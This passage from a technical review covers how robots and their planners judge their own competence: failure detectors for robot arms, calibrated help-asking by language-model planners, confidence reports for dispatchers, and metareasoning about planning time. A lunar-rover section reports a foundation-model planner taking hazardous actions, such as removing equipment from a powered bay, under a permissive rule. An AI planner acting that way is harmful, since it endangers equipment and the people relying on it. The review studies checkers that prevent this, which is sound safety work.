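| FIPER | 69% | 7% | 81% | 85% | 12% | 52% |
| FAIL-Detect's logpZO | 30% | 24% | 81% | 84% | 12% | 45% |
| STAC | – | – | – | 94% | 79% | 24% |

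STAC can't monitor OpenVLA, which plans only one movement at a time and so produces no overlapping plans to compare. With π0, STAC gave the earliest warnings in the table, but only because it raised alarms so readily that it also flagged 79% of the successful runs.

FIPER raised few false alarms with OpenVLA, but when it caught a failure, the first alarm came on average about 73% of the way through the run. Waiting for two warning signs makes an alarm more reliable but leaves less time to act on it.

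With OpenVLA, adding ReAP's early-warning predictor to the detector raised the share of failures caught from 70% to 81%, but also raised false alarms from 21% to 27%, because either part can set off the alarm. With π0, ReAP had fewer false alarms than SAFE but missed more failures. Which method is better for a given robot depends on how disruptive an interruption would be and how much harm a failure would do.

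Detectors also need to be fast because a robot can't wait long between movements. On the researchers' hardware, a newer model called π0.5 took 67 milliseconds to produce a chunk. Adding ReAP's predictor raised the total to 81 milliseconds, while SAFE added almost nothing. STAC and FIPER, which sample several plans, each took about 224 milliseconds.

### KnowNo: asking which action the person meant

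A robot can carry out every movement perfectly and still put the wrong bowl in the microwave because the instruction was ambiguous. Monitoring its movements won't catch this mistake, which happens before the robot moves. KnowNo, a system by Ren and colleagues in which a language model chooses among possible next steps, addresses this kind of mistake.

The language model works from a written description of the scene. Each option has a letter, and the software uses the probability of that letter, because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length.

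To calibrate the system, the researchers collected 400 examples and marked the correct option in each. An example's score is 1 minus the probability the language model gave the correct option. They used the ranking rule to choose a cut-off q, and the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. For example, if q is 0.8 and the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.5, the metal bowl 0.3, and every other option less than 0.2, the robot keeps both bowls and therefore asks for help.

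KnowNo uses the same mathematics as the arm monitors, but where they limit unnecessary alarms, it limits how often the correct option is discarded, and so how often the robot acts on a wrong plan without asking. It doesn't limit how often the robot asks for help. When the researchers replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain option letters, the system still met its target but asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% before.

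For tasks with several steps, the researchers score each example by the lowest probability the model assigned to a correct option at any step. The guarantee then covers the whole plan, much as FAIL-Detect's threshold covers a whole run. They also make the cut-off slightly stricter, so that the guarantee has a 99% chance of holding for the particular 400 examples they collected.

KnowNo was tested in simulation and on real robots. In one test, a UR5 arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences. In another, a mobile robot worked in an office kitchen. The comparison method, Simple Set, uses the same probabilities as KnowNo but without conformal calibration.

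| Test and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting food, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting food, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking questions nearly doubled the completion rate in the sorting test, but the robot asked at least one in 92% of trials. The tests were deliberately full of ambiguous instructions, so a household robot might need to ask less often.

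In the kitchen, KnowNo met its target for plans, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. Its guarantee assumes that the scene description is accurate, that the arm can carry out the chosen step, and that people answer correctly. The Waymo agent who replied "No" about the school bus answered incorrectly. *LBAP* (2024) describes KnowNo as a basic baseline and adds an estimate of whether each option is feasible.

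### What happens after the alarm

The tests of the arm monitors mostly measured whether an alarm was correct and how early it came, while the tests of KnowNo measured whether asking for help led to more completed tasks. Liu and colleagues recorded ReAP's alarms on a real robot but didn't let them change what the robot did, and Gu and colleagues let every run continue to its end.

In one demonstration by Podolinsky and colleagues, VLA-TuG raised an alarm before the gripper missed a toy mushroom. The robot paused, another program moved the wrist camera towards the mushroom, and the policy then completed the grasp. The researchers present this as an illustration and did not measure how often such corrections work.

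We can't answer that question from detection figures alone. Suppose a robot fails in 40 of 100 runs, and its monitor catches 28 of the failures but wrongly interrupts nine successful runs. If stepping in rescues half of the 28 and spoils three of the nine, the number of successes rises from 60 to 71. If it rescues only three and still spoils three, the number stays at 60, even though people have responded to 37 alarms.

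The timing measures also don't account for whether the robot or a person can still prevent the damage after an alarm, which depends on how fast they can respond. An alarm a third of the way through a run may leave plenty of time to straighten a stack of plates, but it is useless if a glass has already slipped. Podolinsky and colleagues' measure is more relevant because it uses the time of the failure, but an alarm at the moment of failure still counts as early.

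A direct test would start the robot many times from matching positions and choose at random whether to act on each alarm. Researchers could then compare completed tasks, broken objects and the time people spent helping.

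## A robot that reports its confidence to its user

The monitors on robot arms raise alarms during a task, but a person deciding whether to send a robot out needs a forecast before it leaves, in terms a non-engineer can understand. In the example of the doughnut truck and the motorcycle gang, a dispatcher can approve or cancel each delivery but doesn't know the truck's software in detail. Israelsen and colleagues use this example to develop Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, a method that produces such forecasts automatically.

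Machine self-confidence is an agent's reported estimate of its ability to carry out a task, given the limits of its knowledge and reasoning. Hutchins and colleagues introduced the idea in 2015, but in their version experts had to enter the confidence levels by hand. The factorized version aims to calculate them from data the planner already has. It divides confidence into five factors so the user can see where the doubt comes from.

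### Trust to the right degree

*Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018) uses the term "algorithmic assurances" for anything designers program into a system to help people trust it to the right degree. A confidence report is one example, and an explanation of the planned route would be another.

The right level of trust can be lower than the user's current level. Israelsen and Ahmed call it misuse when a dispatcher trusts the truck too much and sends it on runs it can't complete, and disuse when the dispatcher trusts it too little and cancels runs it would have completed. They recommend judging an assurance by what people do, because stated trust can be misleading. In an experiment they cite, feedback about a system's performance tended to raise people's stated trust, but their use of the system didn't reflect this.

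### Five sources of doubt

| Factor | Question | What would lower it for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Will the plan meet the user's standard, and by what margin? | An extra stop far from the destination |
| Solver quality | Is the planner good enough for this task? | Too little time to simulate possible routes |
| Model quality | Does the planner's model match the real world? | A model that describes roads and movements too coarsely |
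| Alignment with the user's intent | Has the system understood what the user wants? | Unclear instructions from the dispatcher |
| Past experience | How have similar tasks gone before? | Earlier failures on the same roads |

Israelsen and colleagues have worked out how to compute outcome assessment and solver quality. Both take the truck's model of the world as given, so the truck can estimate them by running simulations. Model quality, alignment and past experience are harder to compute because they concern whether the model was a good choice.

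The truck cannot score its model on a new road network because it has no records of real deliveries there to compare with the model's predictions. Standard statistical tests also need a list of transition probabilities, but many planners use a simulator or a neural network instead.

Alignment requires that the truck's rewards match what the dispatcher wants and that its model include everything that matters. Existing methods for inferring people's preferences could help to check the rewards, but there is no straightforward way to check whether the model leaves something out. If the dispatcher wants the truck to avoid potholes and the model doesn't include them, nothing in the model will reveal the omission.

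To use past experience, the truck would have to decide which earlier tasks, including those of other trucks, are similar enough to count. If high fuel prices led the gang to ambush vehicles instead of chasing them, another delivery company might already know this, but the truck's model has no way to represent the change.

### From simulated deliveries to a score

For outcome assessment, the truck simulates the delivery many times with its chosen plan, adds up the rewards in each run, and compares the totals with the lowest one the user would accept. With the truck's rewards of −100 for each step, −1,000 for meeting the gang and +1,000 for arriving, a minimum total of 0 means that it must arrive within ten steps and avoid the gang. Suppose ten simulated runs give these results:

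| Result | Runs | Total reward | Difference from a minimum of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives after 4 steps | 6 | 600 | 600 above |
| Arrives after 12 steps | 1 | −200 | 200 below |
| Meets the gang after 3 steps | 3 | −1,300 | 1,300 below |

Let G be the average amount by which the runs exceed the minimum, and L the average amount by which they fall short, both calculated over all ten runs. G is then 360 and L is 410. In its simplest form, the score is

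(G − L) / (G + L),

which gives about −0.06 here. The scale runs from −1, when every run falls short, to 1, when every run exceeds the minimum. The truck meets the standard in 60% of the runs, but the score is slightly negative because the captures fall so far short. If the dispatcher accepts arrival within 12 steps, the minimum becomes −200 and the score rises to 0.19, although the truck and its plan are the same.

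A simpler version of the score ignores the margins and subtracts the share of failures from the share of successes. With the original minimum, it would be 0.2, which a user could convert into a 60% chance of success. The full score can't be converted to a probability this way.

Israelsen and colleagues computed the score for three simulated road networks, using the best possible plan for each. The score was −1 on a network where the truck couldn't get past the gang, negative on a network with few routes to the destination, and positive on a network with several escape routes. A low score can therefore mean that the task is hard even with the best possible plan.

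The score can also hide a rare disaster. A 75% chance of gaining 10 and a 25% chance of losing 10 gives a score of 0.5, and so does a 99% chance of gaining 10 and a 1% chance of losing 330. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that very different risks can produce the same score and suggest, among other things, calculating it for several minimums. With a minimum of −20, the first gamble scores 1 and the second scores 0.81.

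### Is the planner good enough?

A low outcome score can also result from poor planning. In one test, Israelsen and colleagues used the network with several escape routes, but the planner hadn't finished its plan. Every simulated run ended below zero, so the outcome score was −1. The forecast was correct for that plan, but a dispatcher might wrongly conclude that no truck could make the delivery.

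*Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) compares solver quality to an athlete's ability. A very good athlete can still be too far behind to win a given game, and a poor athlete may misjudge the chances of winning.

Ideally, the truck would compare its plan with the best possible one, but if it could compute that plan, it would use it. The researchers instead compare the truck's planner with a "trusted solver", a more thorough planner that needs more time or computing power than the truck has. The comparison has three steps:

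1. Before the truck is in use, the trusted solver plans deliveries on many road networks, and simulations record the rewards. The researchers used 341 randomly generated networks.
2. A surrogate model learns to predict the average and spread of these rewards from features of the task, such as the number of intersections. The researchers' surrogate consists of two neural networks.
3. For a new delivery, the truck simulates its own plan and compares the rewards with those the surrogate predicts for the trusted solver.

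The score depends on how much the rewards of the truck's planner overlap with those of the trusted solver, which has the higher average, and how large the gap is compared with the range of rewards in the training tasks. Scores run from 0 (worst) to 2 (best), and 1 means the planner is as good as the solver. In a made-up example, a planner with lower and more variable rewards than the solver scored 0.667 when the range was 5, but 0.002 when the range was 0.05, because the gap was then larger relative to the range.

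In tests on a network with 13 intersections, planners that looked six to ten steps ahead did about as well as the trusted solver, which looked nine steps ahead. On a network with 45 intersections, planners that looked seven or ten steps ahead did far worse than a trusted solver that looked 25 steps ahead. A planner that works well in a small town may therefore be inadequate in a city, and the dispatcher can learn this from the score.

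In those tests, the researchers simulated the trusted solver directly. They tested the surrogate only on the smaller network, so there is little evidence of how well its predictions work for other road layouts. A high score also means little when the trusted solver itself plans badly, as it can on some networks. Solver quality rates the truck's current plan and does not determine whether the truck should spend more time planning.

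### Do people make better decisions with these reports?

*A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) describes an online study in which 255 people acted as the dispatcher. For each of 40 deliveries, participants decided whether to send the truck or cancel. They earned a reward if the delivery succeeded, a heavy penalty if the truck was captured and a light penalty if they cancelled. Depending on their group, participants saw the outcome assessment, the solver quality, both or neither, with the scores converted to a rating scale.

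The reports had a strong positive effect on participants' total scores, a weaker one on their stated trust and a negligible one on how long they took to decide. Participants who received both reports did best. The small effect on trust may be appropriate, because the deliveries were difficult and the reports often gave people good reason for caution.

However, the participants had little to do except decide whether to act on the report. A program that sent the truck whenever the scores were high enough might have done just as well. If so, the study mainly shows that the scores contain useful information.

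*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) gave people a more active role. Its 155 online participants guided a simulated robot across a grid. They could drive the robot, let it drive itself or abort the task, and could switch between the two driving modes at any time. Falling into a crater ended the task, and debris could push the robot off course when it was driving itself.

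Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence on a five-level scale from "very bad" to "very good". One group of participants received reports based on 100 simulated runs, and the other received random reports. Everyone also did some tasks without a report. The researchers separately assigned each participant either a robot that drove well or one that made many of its moves at random.

Participants had significantly fewer failures with accurate reports than with no reports, but they also aborted more tasks, so some of the avoided failures may have become aborted tasks rather than successes. The paper gives the effect size (Cramér's V, where 0 means no effect) as 0.22, but its test statistic implies about 0.15, which is small. The test also treats the 904 tasks as independent, although each participant did several, so the result is less certain than the test implies.

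Good driving by the robot made more difference, with an effect size of 0.35. It also greatly increased stated trust, while accurate reports produced only small increases that weren't statistically significant.

Participants took control more often when the robot reported bad or very bad confidence. But they tended to follow the reports even when the reports were random. An inaccurate report could lead someone to trust a robot that is about to drive into a crater. Conlon and colleagues conclude that a robot needs to assess itself accurately if it reports its confidence.

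### Updating the report during a mission

In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, the robot updates its outcome assessment when something unexpected happens, such as falling debris blocking the route. The update lets its supervisor reconsider who should drive.

The full assessment is too slow to repeat continuously. In the paper's simulation experiments, each assessment took about 46 seconds because it required ten runs of a detailed simulator. The robot therefore runs a 0.003-second check every second and repeats the full assessment only if the check's result falls below a threshold.

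This check uses the surprise index, which is the total probability of all the observations that the model rates as less likely than the actual one. Suppose the model predicts that the robot has driven 5 m by now, with a standard deviation of 1 m. The index is 1 if the robot has driven exactly 5 m, and about 0.05 if it has driven only 3 m. The robot calculates the index for each coordinate of its position and uses the lowest as a working measure of model quality, but it can do this only once the mission has begun.

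The researchers simulated 20 runs in each of three conditions. The index was significantly lower when the robot met a wall or rough ground missing from its model than when the model included the rough ground. Tests of a real wheeled robot with sandbags and a cardboard box gave similar results. In further simulations, a higher threshold made the robot reassess itself more often, which kept its reports more accurate but took more computing time.

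The accuracy figures, however, measure only how up to date the robot's reports were, not whether they correctly predicted success, because the researchers compared the reports with more frequent ones from the same simulator. The task's 60-second limit covered driving time but not the 46-second assessments. On an urgent mission, the robot would have to wait for each new report or keep driving without it.

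The researchers also demonstrated the system with a person who could steer the robot around an obstacle. That person was the paper's first author, so the demonstration doesn't show whether updated reports help other people.

### When the model is wrong

The most serious objection to machine self-confidence is that the truck uses the same model to choose a route and to estimate the route's chance of success. Suppose the model assumes that the gang always chases the truck, but the gang is waiting in ambush at a bridge. The planner may choose the bridge because it seems far from the gang. The simulations will show the truck crossing safely, so the dispatcher will receive a high confidence score for a dangerous route. Running more simulations won't help, and neither will the trusted solver if it uses the same model.

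Israelsen and colleagues reply that users shouldn't read the outcome score in isolation. The outcome score depends on solver quality, and both depend on model quality, so a low model-quality score should make the dispatcher doubt the other two. The dispatcher also sets the standard, so the truck can't raise its score by lowering the standard. The researchers acknowledge that these safeguards are limited, because most of the data still comes from the truck's own model.

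The surprise index supports this reply only in part. In the ambush, the robot might observe nothing surprising until it detects the gang, when it is too late to choose another route. The index also covers only the variables that designers chose to monitor, and it can show that the model is wrong but not how to correct it. In the experiments, the robot could add the new obstacles to its model because its sensors could identify them, with the help of printed tags on the real ones. Without that information, a new assessment would contain the same mistake.

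Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, add a second assessment that judges whether the robot's first prediction is correct. The second assessment is most likely to help if it uses evidence that the first one lacked.

A more direct test is to compare the robot's predictions with what happens. Israelsen and colleagues describe using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the result, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. If a truck always predicts a 90% chance of success but succeeds in only 60% of its runs, its Brier score is 0.33. If it had predicted 60%, the score would be 0.24. A truck that always gets caught and always predicts a 0% chance of success has a perfect score of 0. The test can reveal a wrong model only if the results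 come from real deliveries or from a simulator that doesn't share the model's mistakes.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) addressed the same problem in its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme. According to Israelsen and colleagues, DARPA asked research teams to specify measures of four properties:

- coverage, whether the assessment includes everything that affects competence;
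- correctness, whether the effect of each influence is known;
- fidelity, whether the predicted level of competence is accurate;
- reliability, whether the system maintains the level it reports.

The Brier score measures fidelity. Coverage is much harder to measure because the missing influence may be one nobody has thought of, such as the ambush.

### A language model that reads about its robot

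Some newer robots use a language model to write their control programs. These programs may require equipment the robot doesn't have or an object nobody has seen. In *iAm.md*, Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by giving the model a text file that describes the robot.

The file, which gives the paper its name, lists the robot's joints, sensors and software functions, and what remains unknown. For example, a success message from the gripper's controller means only that the gripper moved as commanded. The robot in the study had no sensor to confirm whether it was still holding an object, so the file lists this as unknown. Before acting, the language-model agent compares the request with the file, a map of nearby objects and the software currently running on the robot. If it finds that the robot can't carry out the request, it reports that the task is blocked.

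Recording what is unknown can prevent some of the mistakes that come from a wrong model. But the software creates the file only once for each robot setup, so the file could become outdated if, for instance, the gripper wears out.

Guarino and colleagues tested the file on one simulated robot, a one-armed TIAGo. The agent had to write a program that made the robot pick up a drink can and put it on a sofa. With the file, it produced a working program in 50.4 minutes, and 4 of its 10 attempts to grasp the can succeeded. Without the file, it still had no working program after 110 minutes, and all 19 of its attempts to grasp the can had failed.

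There was only one run with the file and one without, so the difference in results could be due to chance. The repeated grasp attempts within each run don't make up for this, because they depend on much of the same code. The agent with the file then took 94.5 minutes to adapt its program to move a cube across a table, but there was no comparison run without the file.

The trials measured whether the agent could write a working program and how quickly, but not how often it correctly recognised that the robot couldn't do a task. Measuring that would require a mix of possible and impossible requests.

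*META-Robot* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can look for ways to fill gaps in what it knows. It writes explicit conditions to check after each action and searches for signals from the robot's body that can test them. When the robot picks up a thin towel, for example, a change in joint torque indicates contact, and the agent then checks the gripper and lifts the towel to confirm the grasp. The complete system succeeded in 95.8% of attempts on one set of simulated tasks, compared with 60.0% for other methods. These success rates don't show how accurately the agent judges its own abilities.

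## Planners that judge the quality of their own planning

The doughnut truck also has to decide whether to set off with its current plan or spend another second improving it. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) gives the example of a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. Running its planning software for longer will normally improve the rover's decision, but the storm gets closer in the meantime.

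Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, calls controlling deliberation time a central issue in building robots, because a long search for the best action can make a robot perform worse. Deciding when to stop planning is a kind of metareasoning in which the planner has to estimate how good its plan is and how much better the plan could get.

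### What another second of planning is worth

A robot can stop planning early only if its planner can return a solution when interrupted. Once an anytime algorithm has found a rough solution, it keeps improving that solution and returns the current version whenever the robot stops the algorithm.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated the value of a computation as the improvement it is expected to bring to the robot's decision, minus the loss from the time it takes. Liu (1999) explains in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of their work, that computing is pointless if that loss exceeds the improvement or if the result can't make a difference.

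Suppose a rover has one route that takes 10 minutes and another that it estimates at 12. A closer look would show that the second route takes either 6 minutes (a 25% chance) or 14 (a 75% chance). If it takes 6, the rover will switch and save 4 minutes, so the expected saving is 1 minute. The closer look is worthwhile if it takes 20 seconds, but not if it takes two minutes. If the second route could only turn out to take 11 or 13 minutes, the rover would choose the first one either way, and even a quick look would waste time.

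For an anytime algorithm, researchers often write the same trade-off as

net value = value of the plan − cost of the time spent.

The table applies this to two invented problems, with a penalty of 3 for each second of delay. On the steady problem, each second of planning improves the plan half as much as the one before. On the uneven problem, the planner makes little progress until it finds a way around a crater.

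| Seconds of planning | Cost of delay | Steady: plan value | Steady: net value | Uneven: plan value | Uneven: net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 3 | 66 | 63 | 66 | 63 |
| 2 | 6 | 74 | 68 | 67 | 61 |
| 3 | 9 | 78 | 69 | 68 | 59 |
| 4 | 12 | 80 | 68 | 88 | 76 |
| 5 | 15 | 81 | 66 | 90 | 75 |

On the steady problem, the fourth second of planning would improve the plan by 2 but add a delay penalty of 3, so the rover should stop after three seconds. A rule that compares only the next second's improvement and penalty gives the right answer here. It works whenever the improvements keep shrinking and the penalty per second doesn't, because once the penalty outweighs the improvement, it will do so for every later second too.

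On the uneven problem, the same rule stops the planner after one second, because the next second would add only 1. The rover ends up with a net value of 63 when it could have had 76. Researchers call this rule myopic. A nonmyopic rule lets the planner continue as long as the highest net value predicted for any later moment is above the present one.

### Predicting progress from the current problem

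The rover can't see the rest of the table when it has to decide. Older methods, including those Eric Hansen and Shlomo Zilberstein published in 2001, predict the missing entries from a performance profile, a statistical model of how the planner's solutions usually improve over time. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (2018), point out that engineers often have to solve more than a thousand example problems to build such a profile. They have to rebuild it if they change the planner or the kind of problem. Even then, the profile describes an average, which may be a poor guide to the problem the robot is working on.

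Their own method needs no examples. About ten times a second, a program that runs alongside the planner takes these steps:

1. It adds the quality of the current solution to a record of the planner's progress on this problem.
2. It fits a curve to the whole record.
3. It extends the curve to predict the quality of later solutions.
4. It stops the planner if no later solution is predicted to have a higher net value than the current one.

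The curve has the form

quality at time t = a × g(t + b) + c,

where g is a function that flattens out, such as a logarithm or an arctangent, and the program adjusts a, b and c to fit the record. The prediction improves as the record grows. In one set of tests, the largest gap between the predicted and actual quality started below 21% and ended below 7%.

A smooth curve can predict improvement after a short stall, where a one-step rule tends to stop too early, but it is much less likely to predict a sudden jump. Nothing in a record of 66, 67 and 68 suggests that the next value will be 88, so this method might well stop too early on the uneven problem too.

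Svegliato and colleagues tested it on the travelling salesman problem, in which a program looks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They used problems with 50 to 90 cities and measured how much net value each method lost compared with the best possible result.

| Source of the predictions | Loss with a one-step rule | Loss with a nonmyopic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the current problem | 14–37% | 1.1–1.6% |
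| Performance profile | 34–57% | 1.8–3.7% |

Looking further ahead made far more difference than the source of the predictions. With a nonmyopic rule, which looks further ahead, the older method was within 4% of the best result, so the new method's main advantage may be saving hours of preparation. The new method also had higher average net values on two other standard problems, scheduling jobs on machines and assigning facilities to locations.

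The gain was larger for a robot's path planner, which gradually lowers the chance of hitting an obstacle. On simulated maps of an office and two coal mines, the nonmyopic version of the new method had average net values of 88, 88 and 87, compared with 79, 56 and 71 for the older method. The problems varied a lot with the robot's starting position, and a profile averages over such differences. The new method's one-step version did nearly as well as its nonmyopic version because this planner's improvements shrink steadily.

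The researchers also ran the nonmyopic version on a small wheeled robot in an office full of boxes. When they set a high cost of time, the robot took a dangerous path through the boxes, and when they set a low one, it avoided the boxes entirely. The method worked as intended in both cases, so how much risk the robot takes depends on a number that a person has to choose. More accurate predictions would not correct a bad choice.

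### Where to think, and what to do meanwhile

The stopping rule depends on how good the current plan is. A path planner can estimate its chance of a collision, but when actions have uncertain results, the value of a half-finished plan may be uncertain too. In *Stop! Planner Time* (2024), Budd, Lacerda and Hawes train a model on a planner's past performance to predict the value of its current solution from the time spent so far and the planning algorithm's internal state. They describe the result as the first nonmyopic metareasoning algorithm for planning with Markov decision processes.

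Their later work, *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments* (Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, 2026), also lets the robot choose where and how to plan. In one example, a robot has to cross a radioactive area. A minute of planning is much worse for the robot inside the area than at the edge, so it should do its difficult planning before it goes in. The method outperformed several alternatives on two families of test problems. UMass Amherst's *Research* page describes a related 2022 method that also adjusts the planner's settings while it runs.

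A robot can sometimes also act before it finishes planning. If a truck is reversing towards a car, the car should move out of the way first and work out its route afterwards. Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues (2023), in *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution*, study the trade-off this creates. Starting early gives the robot more time to plan, but the first move may be wrong, which is worst when the robot can't undo it. They prove that finding the best balance is intractable in general, meaning the computation can become impractical as problems get larger. Some special cases are easy to solve, though, and several simple methods that make the best-looking choice at each step performed well in their tests.

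### When the planner is solving the wrong problem

More planning time doesn't help if the planner's model leaves out something important. A navigation planner that assumes empty roads can find a perfect route and still leave the car stuck behind a parked van. *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery* (Svegliato, Wray and colleagues, 2019) describes a self-driving car that estimates whether its normal planner still applies.

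The car keeps a belief, a set of probabilities that it updates with each observation. In this application, the belief covers four possibilities: no obstacle, an obstacle that stays put, one that repeatedly stops and goes (such as a garbage truck), and one that behaves unpredictably (such as an animal). While the road is probably clear, the car runs its navigation planner for a fixed period, then checks for signs that something is blocking the way or moving. If an obstacle is likely, the car suspends the navigation planner and runs an exception handler, a small planner for that kind of obstacle. The car then passes a stationary obstacle at once, passes a stop-and-go one cautiously, or waits for an unpredictable one to move.

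Suppose the car stops behind a vehicle and its belief is 50% stationary, 40% stop-and-go and 10% unpredictable. Then the vehicle moves. If the chance of seeing this is 2% for a stationary obstacle, 50% for a stop-and-go one and 60% for an unpredictable one, Bayes' rule changes the belief to about 4%, 74% and 22%. The car can now pass cautiously, or it can wait or edge forward to gather more evidence. The best choice depends on how bad a delay would be compared with choosing the wrong handler. If the car meets an obstacle that none of its handlers covers, it transfers control to the driver.

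One large planner could in principle handle all of this, but it would need a state for every combination of road position and obstacle state. With 30 intersections and three kinds of obstacle, each with 40 possible states, that makes 30 × 40³, or 1.92 million states. The separate handlers need only 40 states each.

Svegliato and colleagues tested the car on a simulated route with 12 obstacles, three of each kind and three that only a person could handle.

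| Available handlers | Collisions or endless waits | Hand-offs to the driver | Time driven autonomously | Route time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | – | – | – |
| Driver only | 0 | 12 | 51.4% | 750 s |
| Driver, stationary | 0 | 9 | 60.3% | 700 s |
| Driver, stationary, stop-and-go | 0 | 6 | 72.0% | 650 s |
| Driver and all three | 0 | 3 | 84.3% | 600 s |

Each new handler removed exactly three hand-offs and about 50 seconds. The route had three obstacles of each kind, so this would be expected if the car always recognised the obstacle and the handler always worked. The results therefore give little evidence of how the car behaves when its belief is wrong. A prototype also dealt with a parked car, a slow-moving car and an unpredictable pedestrian on a real road, but this was a demonstration without measured error rates.

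The researchers prove that the car can deal with every obstacle it can detect and identify. The proof relies on the car being able to stop and wait until the obstacle no longer blocks the road. It doesn't cover obstacles that the car fails to recognise, which may have been the problem when Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes. The design also assumes that the driver can resolve anything the handlers can't. The researchers left situations with several interacting exceptions, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck, for future work.

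Engineers still have to write the handlers, which is especially hard for robot arms because they can fail in many ways when opening doors or assembling furniture. In *Efficient Recovery Learning using Model Predictive Meta-Reasoning*, Vats, Likhachev and Kroemer (2022) automate part of this work. Their robot discovers how its current strategy fails and uses those failures to make the strategy more robust.

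A robot can also fail when each of its components works properly. *Metareasoning Strategies to Correct Navigation Failures of Autonomous Ground Robots* explains that a path planner that is perfect in theory can still fail because of how it interacts with the software for perception, mapping and choosing goals. A planner's estimate of how good its solution is wouldn't reveal this, because the solution may be correct for the map it received.

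### Safety processes that run beside the planner

An exception handler takes over only after the car has suspended its normal planner. In papers on metareasoning for safety in 2021 and 2022, Svegliato and his co-workers described a newer approach, in which separate safety processes run beside the task planner and each handles one concern. On a rover, one process might track wheel slip while another tracks the battery, and neither would need a model of the rover's scientific mission.

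The processes can trigger conflicting responses. The slip monitor may signal the rover to slow down when the battery monitor signals it to speed up so that it reaches sunlight before its power runs out. The designers then need a rule for resolving the conflict that accounts for how serious each danger is and how much each response would disrupt the task.

Fighter jets already carry a simple safety process of this kind, although the main controller is a human pilot. In May 2016, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on one jet detected an imminent crash, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system only has to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground, which is easier than judging flying in general.

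### Who checks the checker?

A program that decides how long to plan also takes time to run. Another program could decide how long the first one should run, a third could supervise the second, and so on. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* shows that a full analysis of the problem leads to this infinite regress, so it stops after one level and uses fast approximate methods there. A check that takes a millisecond and runs ten times a second uses 1% of the available time, so a second program to manage the checks would be unlikely to save more time than it used.

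According to UMass Amherst, Hansen and Zilberstein's 2001 framework for deciding how to control a planner includes the cost of monitoring the planner's progress.

Sometimes the check isn't worth making. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* introduces the "metareasoning gap", a measure of how much a system could improve by metareasoning. If the two invented problems in the first table are equally common, a rover that always plans for four seconds gets an average net value of 72, while one with a perfect stopping rule gets 72.5. If running a stopping program lowered the average by more than half a point, the rover would do better to always plan for four seconds, however accurate the program was.

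These replies deal with how much computation checking takes, but a checker that uses little computation can still be wrong. The self-driving car's belief depends on its designers' estimates of how each handler behaves and what signals it produces, and the car doesn't test those estimates. As with the second assessment of a robot's confidence, another layer of checking would help only if it had new evidence, such as a record of real outcomes.

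### Language models as planners

A path planner can estimate its chance of collision, but a language model that writes a list of steps for a robot usually provides no comparable measure of the plan's quality. KnowNo addresses this by calibrating the model's probabilities on examples with known answers. Asking a model how confident it is may be less useful, since some of the vision-language models that Pathak and Krishna tested reported the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. They tested the models on diagnosing failures, though, and a model could be better at judging plans.

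Researchers have also applied the value of computation to language models. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that people adjust how much they think to the difficulty of a task, while the usual ways of making a model reason at length use extra computation on every query. The paper develops a training reward that weighs a model's performance against the computation it uses. A model trained this way may learn to stop when more reasoning wouldn't improve its answer, but that doesn't mean it can recognise a wrong answer. If it is confidently mistaken about a plan, it will estimate that further reasoning has little value.

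An outside checker can catch some of these mistakes without judging the whole plan. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) describes a rover whose planner is a foundation model, a large network pre-trained on broad data. A separate rule determines whether the rover acts on the model's proposals. The paper's own rule, AKR, is optimistic about reversible actions and relies on a stricter branch for safety.

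In runs with the complete system, a comparison rule called FF-Replan let the rover act at all 21 of its decision points, and eight of the actions were hazardous. In six, the rover placed an object on a stand that was already occupied, and in two it removed equipment from a bay that was still under power. A separate set of 5,000 trials with AKR produced no hazardous actions. These trials covered observation error rates from 0.1% to 2%, a range that includes the 0.72% measured on the rover.

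The two results come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't directly measure AKR's benefit. Each error rate also had only 1,000 trials, so a hazard that occurs once in 1,000 trials would have about a 37% chance of not appearing in any of them. Even so, the results suggest that a robot with an unreliable planner can be fairly safe if the rule that controls its actions doesn't depend on the planner's own assessment.

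A good checker has to allow useful work with reasonable overhead, since a rule that never let the rover move would also prevent hazardous actions. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* addresses part of this with a theorem that AKR requires only the minimum sensing needed at each decision point. The checker still depends on its sensors and on someone specifying which actions are hazardous. It can confirm that a stand is empty before the rover puts something on it, but it may approve a safe plan that delivers the wrong part.

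## How animals and people monitor their own uncertainty

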